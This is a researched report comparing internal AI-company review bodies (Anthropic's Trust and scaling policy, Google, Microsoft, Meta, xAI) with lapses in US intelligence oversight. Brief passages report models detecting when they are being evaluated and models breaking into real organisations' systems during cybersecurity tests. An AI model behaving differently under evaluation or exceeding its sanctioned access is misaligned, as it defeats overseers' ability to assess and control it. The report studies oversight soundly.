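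Anthropic fulfilled its original four-year promise more than a year early but missed the faster timetable by about 18 months. The Trust may well have had the right to appoint a third director from November 2024 and been slow to use it, which would be more the trustees' failure than the company's. Either way, because of the delay, the Trust seems not to have had its majority yet when Anthropic's board rewrote the company's main safety policy in February 2026.

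The Trust also had trouble keeping its members. Two of the five founding trustees had left by April 2024, and for a time nobody replaced them. One of them, Paul Christiano, joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in 2026. Two more founding trustees left in January 2026, so Shah was the only founding trustee who remained. The former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined that month but stepped down later in the year because Anthropic had hired him as its chief global affairs officer.

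Trustees are not allowed to hold a financial stake in Anthropic, which removes one reason to go easy on the company. But the rule doesn't cover the prospect of a senior job there, which Cuéllar's move suggests could be another reason. There is no sign that this affected his work as a trustee, but a future trustee considering a confrontation with the company's founders will know that the last trustee to leave went to work for them.

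### Who can overrule the trustees?

Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of its stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company argued that the Trust was an experiment that might need correcting, and that the required supermajorities would rise as the Trust gained power. A critic replied that without knowing the exact thresholds and who held the shares, outsiders could not rule out that the Trust was powerless.

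Part of the answer was in the charter. Changing the Trust's powers there requires a special stockholder vote and the approval of 75 per cent of the board. On a board of five with three Trust-appointed directors, four directors would have to agree, including at least two of those three. The critic counted this as a small point in Anthropic's favour. But the separate agreement that governs the Trust was still unpublished and might contain easier ways to change those powers.

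In June 2026 Fortune reported on a paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, with the main reservation that investors have the power to end the Trust. Four months later, Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public made it clearer that the founders matter more than the investors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explained that the seven co-founders will jointly hold one share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose.

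The Trust's board majority depends partly on the founders. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust alone elects three of the seven directors and the other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, and the founders will probably control that committee. KSL reported that Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on the committee.

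If the trustees and the founders disagree about whether to stop a dangerous project, the trustees can count on replacing three directors. For a fourth vote, they need someone whom the founders have accepted and whom the trustees can protect from removal. The blogger thezvi went further in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluding from the filing that the founders and employees, voting together, could overrule the Trust altogether.

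This arrangement has the advantage of shielding the company from investors who want faster growth, and the founders may care more about safety than any shareholder would. But in that case the founders provide the protection, and the Trust adds a check on them mainly after enough of them have left. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Head Topics that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. That test hasn't visibly happened, and the Trust isn't publicly known to have removed a director or asked the board to halt anything.

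Anthropic's board also now has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. It is the closest equivalent to OpenAI's committee, but there is no public information about what it has reviewed or changed.

### What has Anthropic's scaling policy changed?

Day to day, management makes the decisions about dangerous models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards models need as they become more capable, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide what the policy requires in each case. The officer also approves training and release decisions and makes sure the company carries out the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, took over the role in October 2024. He has the standing to be heard inside the company, but he also helps lead the research whose results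 he has to judge.

Under the policy, staff can report violations to the officer anonymously, and reports about his own conduct go to the board. Anthropic had also set up an executive risk council by March 2025, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, but the company hasn't published an account of the council's decisions.

The best evidence that Anthropic's policy constrains its decisions is the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Tests suggested that the model might help a novice produce biological weapons, but the company could neither confirm nor rule out that the model had crossed the policy's threshold. Anthropic released it under AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include stronger security for the weights and filters that block weapons-related answers. It did so even though the protections cost money to build and the uncertainty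 gave managers an easy excuse to delay them.

The same launch drew a serious complaint about a dropped promise. In 2023 Anthropic had committed to defining Level 4, the next set of protections, by the time it reached Level 3. It had since dropped that commitment, and the change was missing from the main list of changes on its website, although it appeared in a marked-up copy of the policy. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 text was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the current policy defined the capabilities that would call for Level 4. But the company had promised more than that in 2023, including specific tests to give early warning of those capabilities.

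Anthropic's spokesperson also objected to the suggestion that the company could change its policy whenever it liked. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them, and the company consults the Trust. This is a real procedure, but the trustees have no vote in it, and the two people who propose changes are among those the policy constrains most.

That procedure came under more strain in February 2026, when Anthropic published version 3 of the policy and removed its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for this change is that if one careful developer stops, less careful ones carry on, and the world may be no safer. An earlier version of the policy already relied on a milder form of this argument. It allowed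 Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had built an equally dangerous model without them, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

A company can nearly always make this argument, since some competitor will usually be close behind. After the rewrite, an officer or trustee who wants to stop a project can therefore no longer cite a public promise to stop, and has to persuade the company each time.

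Anthropic paused some work that summer without such a promise. In August 2026 it announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, after its models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. It isn't clear who made these decisions. It was probably management, because the policy gives it that role and there is no public evidence that the Trust or the board ordered either pause. According to thezvi, Anthropic accepted outside evaluators inside the company in its share filing, but treated any general slowdown in AI development as something the whole industry would have to do together.

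Everyone who reviews Anthropic's models depends on the same tests. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the company told investors that models may detect when they are being evaluated, and that this significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. If a test result is misleading, an officer, a board committee and five trustees who all rely on it offer little more protection than one of them would.

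### Google's councils

Google DeepMind has described two internal bodies. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, which senior executives chair, reviews research and products against Google's AI principles. Its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from very capable future systems. The company has published little about what either council has stopped or changed.

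An older case from another part of Google is more informative. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud business had turned down a financial firm that wanted to use AI to help decide whom to lend money to. An internal panel had discussed the idea for weeks and feared that the system would repeat existing racial and gender biases. Google gave up revenue from a willing customer, so the refusal is unlikely to have been only a gesture. However, the account comes from Google's own executives, and a lending tool is very different from a model that can attack computer networks.

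In March 2019, Google announced an eight-member external council to advise it on AI ethics. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration, and another member resigned. Google dissolved the council a little more than a week after announcing it, before it could review anything, so we can learn more from this case about choosing members than about oversight.

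Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in late March 2025 but published no safety report for about three weeks, and critics found the first version thin. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. If it had, the councils may have done their work on time. But because Google classed the release as experimental, it postponed the report that would have let outsiders check, even though the public was already using the model.

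### Microsoft's refusals

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI writes the company's internal AI rules and reviews sensitive uses, such as those that could affect someone's legal rights or cause injury. Before the office existed, Microsoft had a committee of executives and researchers called Aether. Eric Horvitz, who helped lead Aether, said in 2018 that Microsoft had given up significant sales because of the committee's advice and had written limits on facial recognition into other contracts.

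A year later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described one refusal in more detail. Microsoft had declined to supply a California law enforcement agency with facial recognition for officers' cars and body cameras, because the technology made more mistakes with women and people from minorities, and officers would have stopped innocent people as a result. Smith didn't credit a particular committee with the decision. The 2021 Reuters report added that Microsoft had restricted its voice-imitation software after an internal review.

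These are some of the clearest interventions by any company in this comparison, and each concerned a customer or product that Microsoft could have profited from. But they predate the race to release large language models. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the approval of the safety board it shared with OpenAI. In 2023 it cut a separate team that had helped product designers apply its ethical principles, though it said it had added people to responsible AI work elsewhere. The panel could refuse a police contract in 2019, but it may have much less influence over the company's most important product.

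### Meta's approvals

In May 2025, NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk reviews of new products and features. Previously, human reviewers had to approve most changes. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch.

Meta answered that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep people for new or complicated problems. That could improve oversight if reviewers spent the time saved on the hardest cases. But it depends on how the system sorts cases, and the system relies on answers from the people who want to launch the product. NPR also found that Meta had considered automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

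The second case is worse for Meta because the reviewers did take part. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, and said that those passages were mistaken and contrary to its policies.

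Nobody bypassed these reviewers or hid the rules from them. The approvals may have been formalities, with each department checking its own part of a document more than 200 pages long, or the reviewers may have come to see the examples as normal. The company changed the rules within days of a journalist asking about them, after several rounds of review had approved them.

### xAI's missing thresholds

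There is much less to report about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 with specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities and a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In the final version, published that August, xAI removed the thresholds and said only that it "may" give outside testers access. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions and found no clear justification for the changes.

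xAI released Grok 4 in July, between the two versions, and the model's results on hacking tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. Credit Suisse did something similar with its limit on Archegos. xAI may have had a better reason for the change than these results, such as believing that the draft's tests measured danger poorly, but outsiders can't assess that reason unless xAI gives it. xAI also released Grok 4 without the usual document on safety results, despite having committed to share them.

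### How good are the companies' written rules?

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies that had promised such documents at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100 per cent on one where it meets the highest standard. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment. One researcher scored the criteria on governance, another scored the rest, and two more checked the results for consistency.

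Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 and a median of 18. Scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score only 54 per cent. On governance alone, it would score 75 per cent, compared with a median of 20. Most companies could therefore improve their review bodies a good deal by adopting rules that competitors have already written.

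The table gives the scores that bear most directly on review bodies:

| Company | Governance overall | Board risk committee | Oversight body outside the board | Executive risk officer | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 10% |
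| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Anthropic relies on an officer and an outside trust, while OpenAI relies on a board committee and a staff advisory group, for which it scored another 90 per cent. Microsoft scored highest of the 12 companies on internal audit, but Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether its auditors examine AI risks or only check that staff followed procedure. All 12 scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish.

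The scores measure written commitments, as Stelling and colleagues emphasise, so a company can score low despite strong unpublished practices, or high while ignoring a well-written policy. The South Korean company Naver scored 90 per cent for its board's role in risk decisions but 10 per cent overall. Anthropic's scores are out of date because they apply to the policy it replaced in February 2026 and don't count its new board committee. SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check G42's.

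The scores match the companies' documented decisions poorly. Google DeepMind has the lowest governance score in the table, although Google is one of the few companies with a documented refusal. Meta scored 75 per cent for its rules on who may approve a release, yet its staff approved the chatbot rules. The mismatch arises partly because the frameworks cover catastrophic risks, while most of the known decisions concerned other harms. Very few decisions about catastrophic risks are documented at any company, so there is little to compare with the scores.

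| Company | Documented interventions | Documented failures | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4; the Trust's appointments to the board; pauses in summer 2026 | Third Trust-appointed director late; promise on Level 4 dropped | Who ordered the pauses; any decision of the board's safety committee; any launch the Trust affected |
| Google | Refusal of a lending project | External council dissolved in 2019; late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Any release that DeepMind's councils stopped |
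| Microsoft | Sales refused on Aether's advice; limits on voice imitation | GPT-4 test in India without joint approval | Any refusal of a recent large model |
| Meta | Chatbot rules withdrawn, but only after a journalist asked | Several departments approved those rules | How often human reviewers overrule the automated system; any release its leaders refused |
| xAI | Nothing public | Grok 4 released without the promised safety results; thresholds removed | Who reviews releases, and whether anyone has stopped one |
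| OpenAI, for comparison | Two formal requests for delay by its board committee | Warnings missed before the Hugging Face attack | Which models the committee delayed, and why |

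## What happened to oversight of secret government programmes?

American presidents have had committees to review secret programmes since the late 1940s. Declassified papers, court orders and congressional inquiries now show how some of those reviews worked. In three cases, oversight lapsed even though the body responsible kept its legal powers. The committee that approved covert operations almost stopped meeting in the early 1970s and voted by telephone. The board responsible for reporting illegal spying had no members for two years and referred no cases for more than five years. A surveillance court renewed a telephone records programme about ten times while the agency running the programme described it falsely to the judges.

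### Covert operations approved by telephone

A covert operation is a government's secret, plausibly deniable attempt to influence events abroad, such as by paying a political party or arming a guerrilla group. From February 1970, major or politically sensitive operations needed the 40 Committee's approval. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, chaired the committee. Its other members were the CIA's director, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and senior officials from the State and Defense departments. The committee replaced the 303 Committee, partly because the press had learned the older committee's name, according to the Office of the Historian's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions*.

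Congress opened two inquiries into the intelligence agencies in 1975. The Senate published the findings of its inquiry, led by Frank Church, in volumes that include the Church Committee's *The President's Office*. The House voted against releasing the report of its inquiry, led by Otis Pike, but someone leaked it. The House Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Unexpurgated Pike Report* (1992) later made the full text available. Pike's staff had read every record of the 40 Committee's approvals since 1965. William Colby, then the CIA's director, had reservations about the staff's conclusions but did not substantially dispute the facts.

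Under the normal procedure, members received a written proposal, heard a CIA officer present it, and discussed it. Most approvals from 1965 to 1972 followed a meeting, and members met regularly in Nixon's first years. Later, couriers delivered the proposals and members answered by telephone. The House Select Committee on Intelligence counted one formal meeting in 1972 and none in 1973 or 1974, so members must have made all their decisions in those last two years without a formal meeting.

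The Church Committee partly excused the review committee's use of telephone calls in place of meetings. The CIA was proposing fewer operations by then, and members still met to discuss major new ones, including nine times in 1975 on Angola. A telephone call may well be enough to renew a small subsidy, but a member on the telephone doesn't hear his colleagues' objections. Pike's staff also found that members sometimes received only the barest details, or learned that the president had already started the operation. The review committee had one full-time professional staff member, and its members were among the busiest officials in government.

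A declassified memo describes how this shifted power to the chairman, Henry Kissinger. Rob Roy Ratliff, the committee's executive secretary, noted in *Potential Embarrassment re 40 Committee Descriptions* (1974) that the committee had met only once since April 1972. He wrote that Kissinger had become the "final arbiter" when members disagreed, and that the State Department's member had lost most often. Two days earlier, the State Department's spokesman had told reporters that the committee decided unanimously and that the president then approved every decision. Ratliff warned the White House that this was inaccurate.

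### Operations that never reached the committee

The CIA's director chose which projects to submit to the committee for approval, mainly based on their political sensitivity. A 1963 CIA study found that the committee's predecessor had separately approved only 86 of 550 agency projects, or 16 per cent, during most of 1962. The Church Committee found that the approving committee and its predecessors had individually considered 14 per cent of several thousand projects since 1961.

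These figures look worse than they are. According to the CIA's 1972 manual, the committee might approve a propaganda programme as a whole, while the agency kept a separate project for each media contact it used. If those small projects didn't require approval, the 14 per cent figure doesn't measure how much the committee covered of what it was supposed to review. To calculate that, we would need to know how many projects were major or sensitive, and the CIA's own director decided which ones were.

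A small project could also become dangerous. The CIA recruited an agent, code-named QJ/WIN, to find people with criminal connections in Europe. This was the kind of low-risk step that the CIA could approve internally, and senior CIA officials testified that such projects fell within a general policy approved at the level of the National Security Council. The CIA later considered using QJ/WIN in a programme to carry out assassinations when required.

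President Nixon kept an operation in Chile from the committee. Salvador Allende won the most votes in Chile's presidential election of 4 September 1970, but the country's congress still had to confirm a winner. A Senate investigator testified in the *Statement of Gregory F. Treverton* that the committee met on 8 and 14 September to discuss what to do. Nixon separately ordered the CIA to promote a military coup and told its officials not to consult the committee, according to the Church Committee's *Covert Action as a Vehicle for Foreign Policy Implementation*. Earlier that year, he had signed the directive that required such operations to go to the committee.

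The CIA's director sat on the committee but had orders to run an operation that he could not raise with his colleagues there. The minutes of the September meetings would still show that the committee was working hard on Chile.

CIA officials also decided on their own initiative not to tell the committee's predecessor about a plot to kill Fidel Castro with the help of underworld figures.

From October 1969, the committee had to review every approved operation once a year, and any operation that went 12 months without a review would end automatically. In practice, this rule did little to limit operations, because members often renewed them by telephone. The Church Committee found that some operations had lasted 20 to 25 years.

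Some evidence suggests this kind of committee could work. In a 1967 memo, the CIA wrote that members had questioned, amended and sometimes refused its proposals, and that State Department objections had changed or stopped plans to interfere in elections. The CIA had an interest in appearing well supervised, but its claims are specific. They mostly concern years when the members met every week.

### The case for small, secret review

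A small group that decides quickly and in secret can protect people's lives. If a newspaper names a foreign politician on the CIA's payroll, his government may imprison him, and other sources will be less willing to help. Each additional person who reads a proposal makes such a leak a little more likely. In the early 1950s, the government added staff from another board to the panel that reviewed covert operations. The larger panel proved cumbersome and potentially insecure, and in 1953 it went back to a smaller membership. The leak of Pike's report suggests that worries about leaks were reasonable.

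The Church Committee accepted that wide consultation and secrecy conflict. But the 40 Committee's members already received the proposals by courier, so meeting in person would not have disclosed any new secrets to them. The need to protect sources also doesn't explain very well why Nixon bypassed the committee on Chile, because the officials he excluded were trusted with the CIA's other plans for the country. Speed is a better argument in an emergency, but the committee met nine times on Angola in one year, so it could presumably have met more than once in two years.

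Secrecy also protected the president from blame. Richard Helms, a former CIA director, testified that the committee served as a "circuit-breaker" so that operations would not explode in the president's face. Subordinates who wanted their superiors to be able to deny an operation had a reason to tell them less about it, so the officials responsible for controlling operations might know too little to do so.

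Congress removed much of this protection in 1974. Under the Hughes-Ryan amendment, the CIA could spend money on a covert operation only if the president found it important to national security and informed several congressional committees. In February 1976, President Ford abolished the 40 Committee in a directive now in the Ford Library. Its successor, the Operations Advisory Group, included the secretaries of state and defense themselves and had to meet formally before advising the president.

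The amendment seems to have had an effect even before Ford's reform. In *Memorandum for the Record*, Ratliff (1975) reported that Kissinger asked a State Department official at a January meeting to write down his objections to an operation so that the president could decide, adding that the president would probably approve it anyway. In *Memorandum From the 40 Committee Executive Secretary*, Ratliff reported that three members approved a proposal for Portugal and State did not, and attached a finding for the president to sign. By contrast, when the State Department's member had reservations about action in Chile in June 1970, Ratliff found no record that anyone had submitted the decision to Nixon.

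### A watchdog with no members

Ford's 1976 reforms also created the Intelligence Oversight Board, a small group of civilians who reported to the president. Its main duty was to tell him and the attorney general about intelligence activities it believed might be unlawful. In 1996 it published a critical review of the CIA's conduct in Guatemala, which shows that it was once capable of serious work.

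Five years later the board had no members. It stayed empty for the first two years of George W. Bush's presidency, according to UPI (2007). That period included the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the large expansion of surveillance that followed.

After the September 11 attacks, the FBI told the Intelligence Oversight Board about a few hundred cases in which its agents had broken laws or internal rules. The board didn't identify which of these were violations of law, and it sent the attorney general no reports of illegal activity for five and a half years. It made its first referrals in the spring of 2007, about violations from 2006. *In Intelligence World, a Mute Watchdog* (Solomon, 2007) made this public in the Washington Post, based on what the Justice Department had told Congress.

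Empty seats explain why the board made no referrals before early 2003. For about four more years, it apparently had members but still referred nothing. *White House Names Three to Intel Oversight Board* (Federation of American Scientists, 2006) recorded that Bush announced the appointment of a retired admiral, a lawyer and a former commerce secretary in February 2006. The first referrals followed about a year later. The new members may have prompted them, or the board may have responded to interest from Congress.

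Talking Points Memo's *'A Mute Watchdog'*, quoting the Post, noted that the FBI sent copies of its reports directly to the attorney general, Alberto Gonzales. The lack of board review could be defended on the grounds that he already knew, but the copies contained the FBI's account of its own agents, and the board's job was to give an independent opinion. The arrangement also made it easy for everyone to assume that someone else was handling the matter, since the FBI had reported the violations and Gonzales could expect the board to pick out the serious ones.

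The recovery was short, because the White House rewrote the board's mandate in early 2008, less than eight months after the Post's article. emptywheel's *The Incredible Disappearing PFIAB* (2008) quoted an analysis that listed what had been removed, including the board's duties to take illegal activities directly to the attorney general and to review the agencies' guidelines. The White House gave the director of national intelligence the main responsibility for reporting possible crimes.

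The following year, the board's parent body, which advises the president on intelligence, had no members. Its counsel said it was "kind of running on autopilot", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *White House Intel Advisory Board Has No Members*. He pointed out that the agencies still had to report to it regularly. The agencies had the same duty in 2001, when nobody was there to judge their reports.

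### How the NSA misinformed its court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court consists of federal judges who decide in secret whether the government may carry out certain kinds of surveillance. On 24 May 2006 it first allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect telephone records in bulk. The records included which numbers called each other and when, but not what people said. The court let analysts search for a number only if they had a reasonable suspicion, based on facts they could state, that it was linked to terrorism. The government had to ask the court to renew its permission about every 90 days.

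The NSA already had an "alert list" of telephone numbers that it used to decide which incoming data to look at first. After the court's approval, the agency adapted the list to check the new records too (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2009). Every day, the system compared the records with the numbers on the list, including thousands that had never met the court's new standard.

The NSA described the alert list inaccurately in its reports to the court, and several officials swore to statements that contradicted the agency's practice. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told the judges that there was "no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system, which he thought had probably contributed to the mistake. Presumably, some engineers knew which numbers were on the list and some lawyers knew what the court had ordered, but nobody put the two facts together,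 as with the O-ring data at NASA.

Lawyers from outside the NSA found the error after it had lasted two years and eight months. On 9 January 2009, Justice Department officials attended an NSA briefing where the alert list came up. According to the Department of Justice (2009), they emailed the agency the same day to check that they had understood how the list worked. On 15 January the department told the court that it had found a violation.

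The court responded forcefully:

- On 28 January, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court demanded to know who in the executive branch had known how the alert list worked. It raised the possibility of punishing officials for contempt or referring them to investigators.
- It also told the NSA to check its separate internet records programme for similar problems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT*.
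- On 2 March, Judge Reggie Walton ordered the NSA to get the court's approval for each search of the telephone records, except in emergencies.

The government had assured Walton that it was already fixing the problem. Lawfare's *Latest NSA Documents IV* reported that he was largely unconvinced and described his ruling as "at-times caustically-worded". His order of 2 March suspended the failed arrangement in which the agency decided for itself whether each number met the standard.

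The NSA also reviewed the system from end to end and kept finding problems. It reported further violations in late February and in April, and Homan and Kincaid (2014) noted more in September. These reports probably mean that the NSA was still breaking the rules, but also that the court was finally hearing about the violations, which was a real improvement.

James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, declassified the papers in September 2013. In a statement reproduced in *DNI Clapper Declassifies Intelligence* (2013), he blamed a lack of shared understanding among parts of the NSA and called the false descriptions unintentional. He also argued that several oversight processes had worked as designed and uncovered the problems. Government lawyers did find the error and report it without any leak or scandal, but the same processes had missed it through about ten renewals.

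### Who noticed, and how quickly

The five conditions for oversight failed in different combinations. The court had judges and the power to stop the programme, but the NSA wasn't following the court's order, and its false reports hid this from the judges.

| Body | Conditions that failed | Time before the lapse came to light | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 Committee | Hearing of operations in time; staff and time to judge them | About five years for the Chile bypass, about three for the missing meetings | Journalists, then Congress | Approval by the president, reports to Congress, compulsory meetings |
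| Intelligence Oversight Board | Having members; then judging the reports it received | Almost six years | Congress and the press | A few referrals, then a weaker mandate |
| Surveillance court | Learning what the agency did; having its orders carried out | Two years and eight months | Justice Department lawyers | Approval of each search, a review of the whole system |

Insiders knew about some of these lapses much earlier. Ratliff wrote in September 1974 that the 40 Committee hadn't been meeting, but he was worried that journalists would embarrass the White House, and he didn't propose that the committee meet. The board's staff must have known that its seats were empty. These lapses were unlikely to alarm people who dealt with them every week.

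The surveillance court's problem was discovered fastest, probably because the Justice Department's lawyers had clearance to attend the briefing, didn't work for the NSA, and had to answer to a judge for what the government told the court. In the other two cases, correction depended on Congress or the press. The Church Committee found the same pattern in domestic intelligence, where many illegal or abusive operations ended only after exposure or the threat of it.

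### Overseers who can look for themselves

Some European overseers have direct access to an agency's records, so they don't have to rely on its description of them. The Dutch review committee has unlimited, independent access to the data of the AIVD, the country's general intelligence service, according to GUARDINT's *Features of oversight bodies*. France's commission can see the intelligence that agencies collect through surveillance, their transcripts, and their registers of the techniques they used.

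Overseers with such access can test whether a safeguard works. Suppose a law forbids an agency to keep calls between lawyers and their clients, and the agency says a filter removes them. An overseer can search the database for lawyers' numbers to see whether any calls remain. interface's *Data-driven Intelligence Oversight* (2019) recommended this kind of test because independent bodies rarely check such filters. At the NSA, an overseer with this access would have found the problem the first time they compared the alert list with the numbers that met the court's standard.

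Norway has one of the better public records of what such an overseer finds. Its parliament appoints the EOS Committee to oversee all the country's intelligence, surveillance and security services, and the law entitles the committee to see their archives and registers. The committee's *Annual Report 2018* (2019) dealt with the foreign intelligence service's collection of the content of a Norwegian citizen's communications, and stated that the service may not go through content it has collected illegally. In its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the committee followed up the police security service's failure to delete enough information from its registers. Someone has to check the registers because an agency could easily report in good faith that it had deleted information when it had not.

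The EOS Committee was still publishing in 2026, and its *Annual report for 2025* (2026) also covered military intelligence and special forces. Regular publication is itself a safeguard, because Norwegians would probably notice within about a year if the committee fell silent. The American board was silent for almost six years before the public found out.

Norway's services are far smaller than America's, and its committee might struggle to oversee a system that, according to the NSA's director, nobody fully understood. Direct access also reveals only what someone has recorded. It could have exposed the alert list, but Nixon's order on Chile went to a few people at the CIA, so an overseer would have had to know whose files to ask for.

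## Are government bodies that oversee AI use still working?

In its first week, in January 2025, the second Trump administration removed three of the four members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, 17 inspectors general and every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board. Each of these watchdogs could examine government programmes or security failures involving AI, though none was created to oversee it. The privacy board could no longer act as a board, the inspectors general's offices continued under other people, and the Cyber Safety Review Board had nobody left to finish an inquiry it had begun. The White House kept the committees that agencies had set up to govern AI, but it is hard to find out what those committees have changed.

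### What one member can do

The privacy board's work on counterterrorism includes programmes that use AI, such as facial recognition at airports. No more than three of its five members may come from one party. One seat was already empty when Trump dismissed the three Democrats, on 22 January according to Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. Only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained, which left the board two members short of a quorum.

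The board had already planned for periods without a quorum. It first wrote guidance in 2017, and in October 2024 it adopted a fuller policy, PCLOB's *Sub-Quorum Authorities and Operations When the Position of Chair is Vacant* (2024). The table lists the policy's main rules.

| Action | With a quorum | With one member | With no members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a new oversight project | Yes | No | No |
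| Issue a report or advice in the board's name | Yes | No | No |
| Publish a staff report on a project opened earlier | Yes | If the member approves | No |
| Ask the attorney general for a subpoena | Yes | No | No |
| Brief Congress on existing work | Yes | Yes | Yes, by staff |

The policy kept the staff working, but it also gave the board's one remaining member a veto over everything they publish. Without a quorum, the staff can't formally ask an agency head to cooperate. If the FBI withheld documents, the board's lawyer could do little beyond raising it with the FBI's lawyers.

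Williams defended the arrangement in a February 2025 speech, saying that the full board had adopted the policy and that experienced lawyers, analysts and technologists were still at work. According to Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*, she also acknowledged that the board could not open new projects until two more members joined her.

That November she reported that the board had just had the most productive year in its history. PCLOB's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* lists reports on five subjects, including the terrorist watchlist and facial recognition in aviation security, which is a considerable amount of work for a board with fewer than 30 employees. But the financial year began in October 2024, so the board had a quorum for almost four of the twelve months, and the staff were also finishing projects that earlier members had chosen. A board without a quorum can publish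 a good deal for a year or two by completing projects that were already authorised, so its output is a poor guide to whether it can still respond to a new programme.

### The surveillance report of April 2026

The clearest test of the one-member arrangement was Congress's decision on whether to renew Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. Agencies also collect Americans' messages this way, and the FBI can search for them afterwards. The law was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Eighteen days earlier, staff at the privacy board (PCLOB) published the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which names Williams as the board's only member.

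The staff found the programme valuable and said that compliance had improved. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a favourable account on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, cited some of their figures. The FBI had followed its rules on searches for Americans in 98.5 per cent of cases, and almost two-thirds of the president's daily intelligence briefings in 2025 contained information from the programme. The staff had access to secret files and gathered material that the public could not have obtained.

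The staff were also concerned that agents had become reluctant to make proper searches and that the FBI might now be searching too little. Its searches for Americans had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to about 7,400 in 2025. Annual figures in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) show that the number fell to 5,518 in 2024 and then rose by about a third in 2025, which suggests that any reluctance was easing, although The Volokh Conspiracy described the number as continuing to drop.

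Civil liberties groups challenged the report's authority more than its facts. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nextgov that it was "a BethCLOB report", because the law was meant to create an independent board with several members. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, called it a solo publication by Williams and complained that intelligence agencies were circulating it as the board's current oversight. A board spokesperson replied that the staff had followed rules adopted by a full board.

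The board labeled the document a "Staff Report" on its cover, so it didn't misrepresent what it was. But the missing members would probably have changed the recommendations. In the board's 2023 report on the same law, the three Democrats formed a majority that wanted a court to approve searches for Americans' information, and Williams dissented. A full board in 2026 might have split the same way on the same evidence, and Congress would then have read both arguments before it voted.

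### Can the removed members return?

Two of the three Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued over their removal. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for them in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended his order on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Firing of Federal Privacy Board Democrats Reinstated*, the court reasoned that such officials are protected from removal only if a law explicitly says so, and the law that created the board does not.

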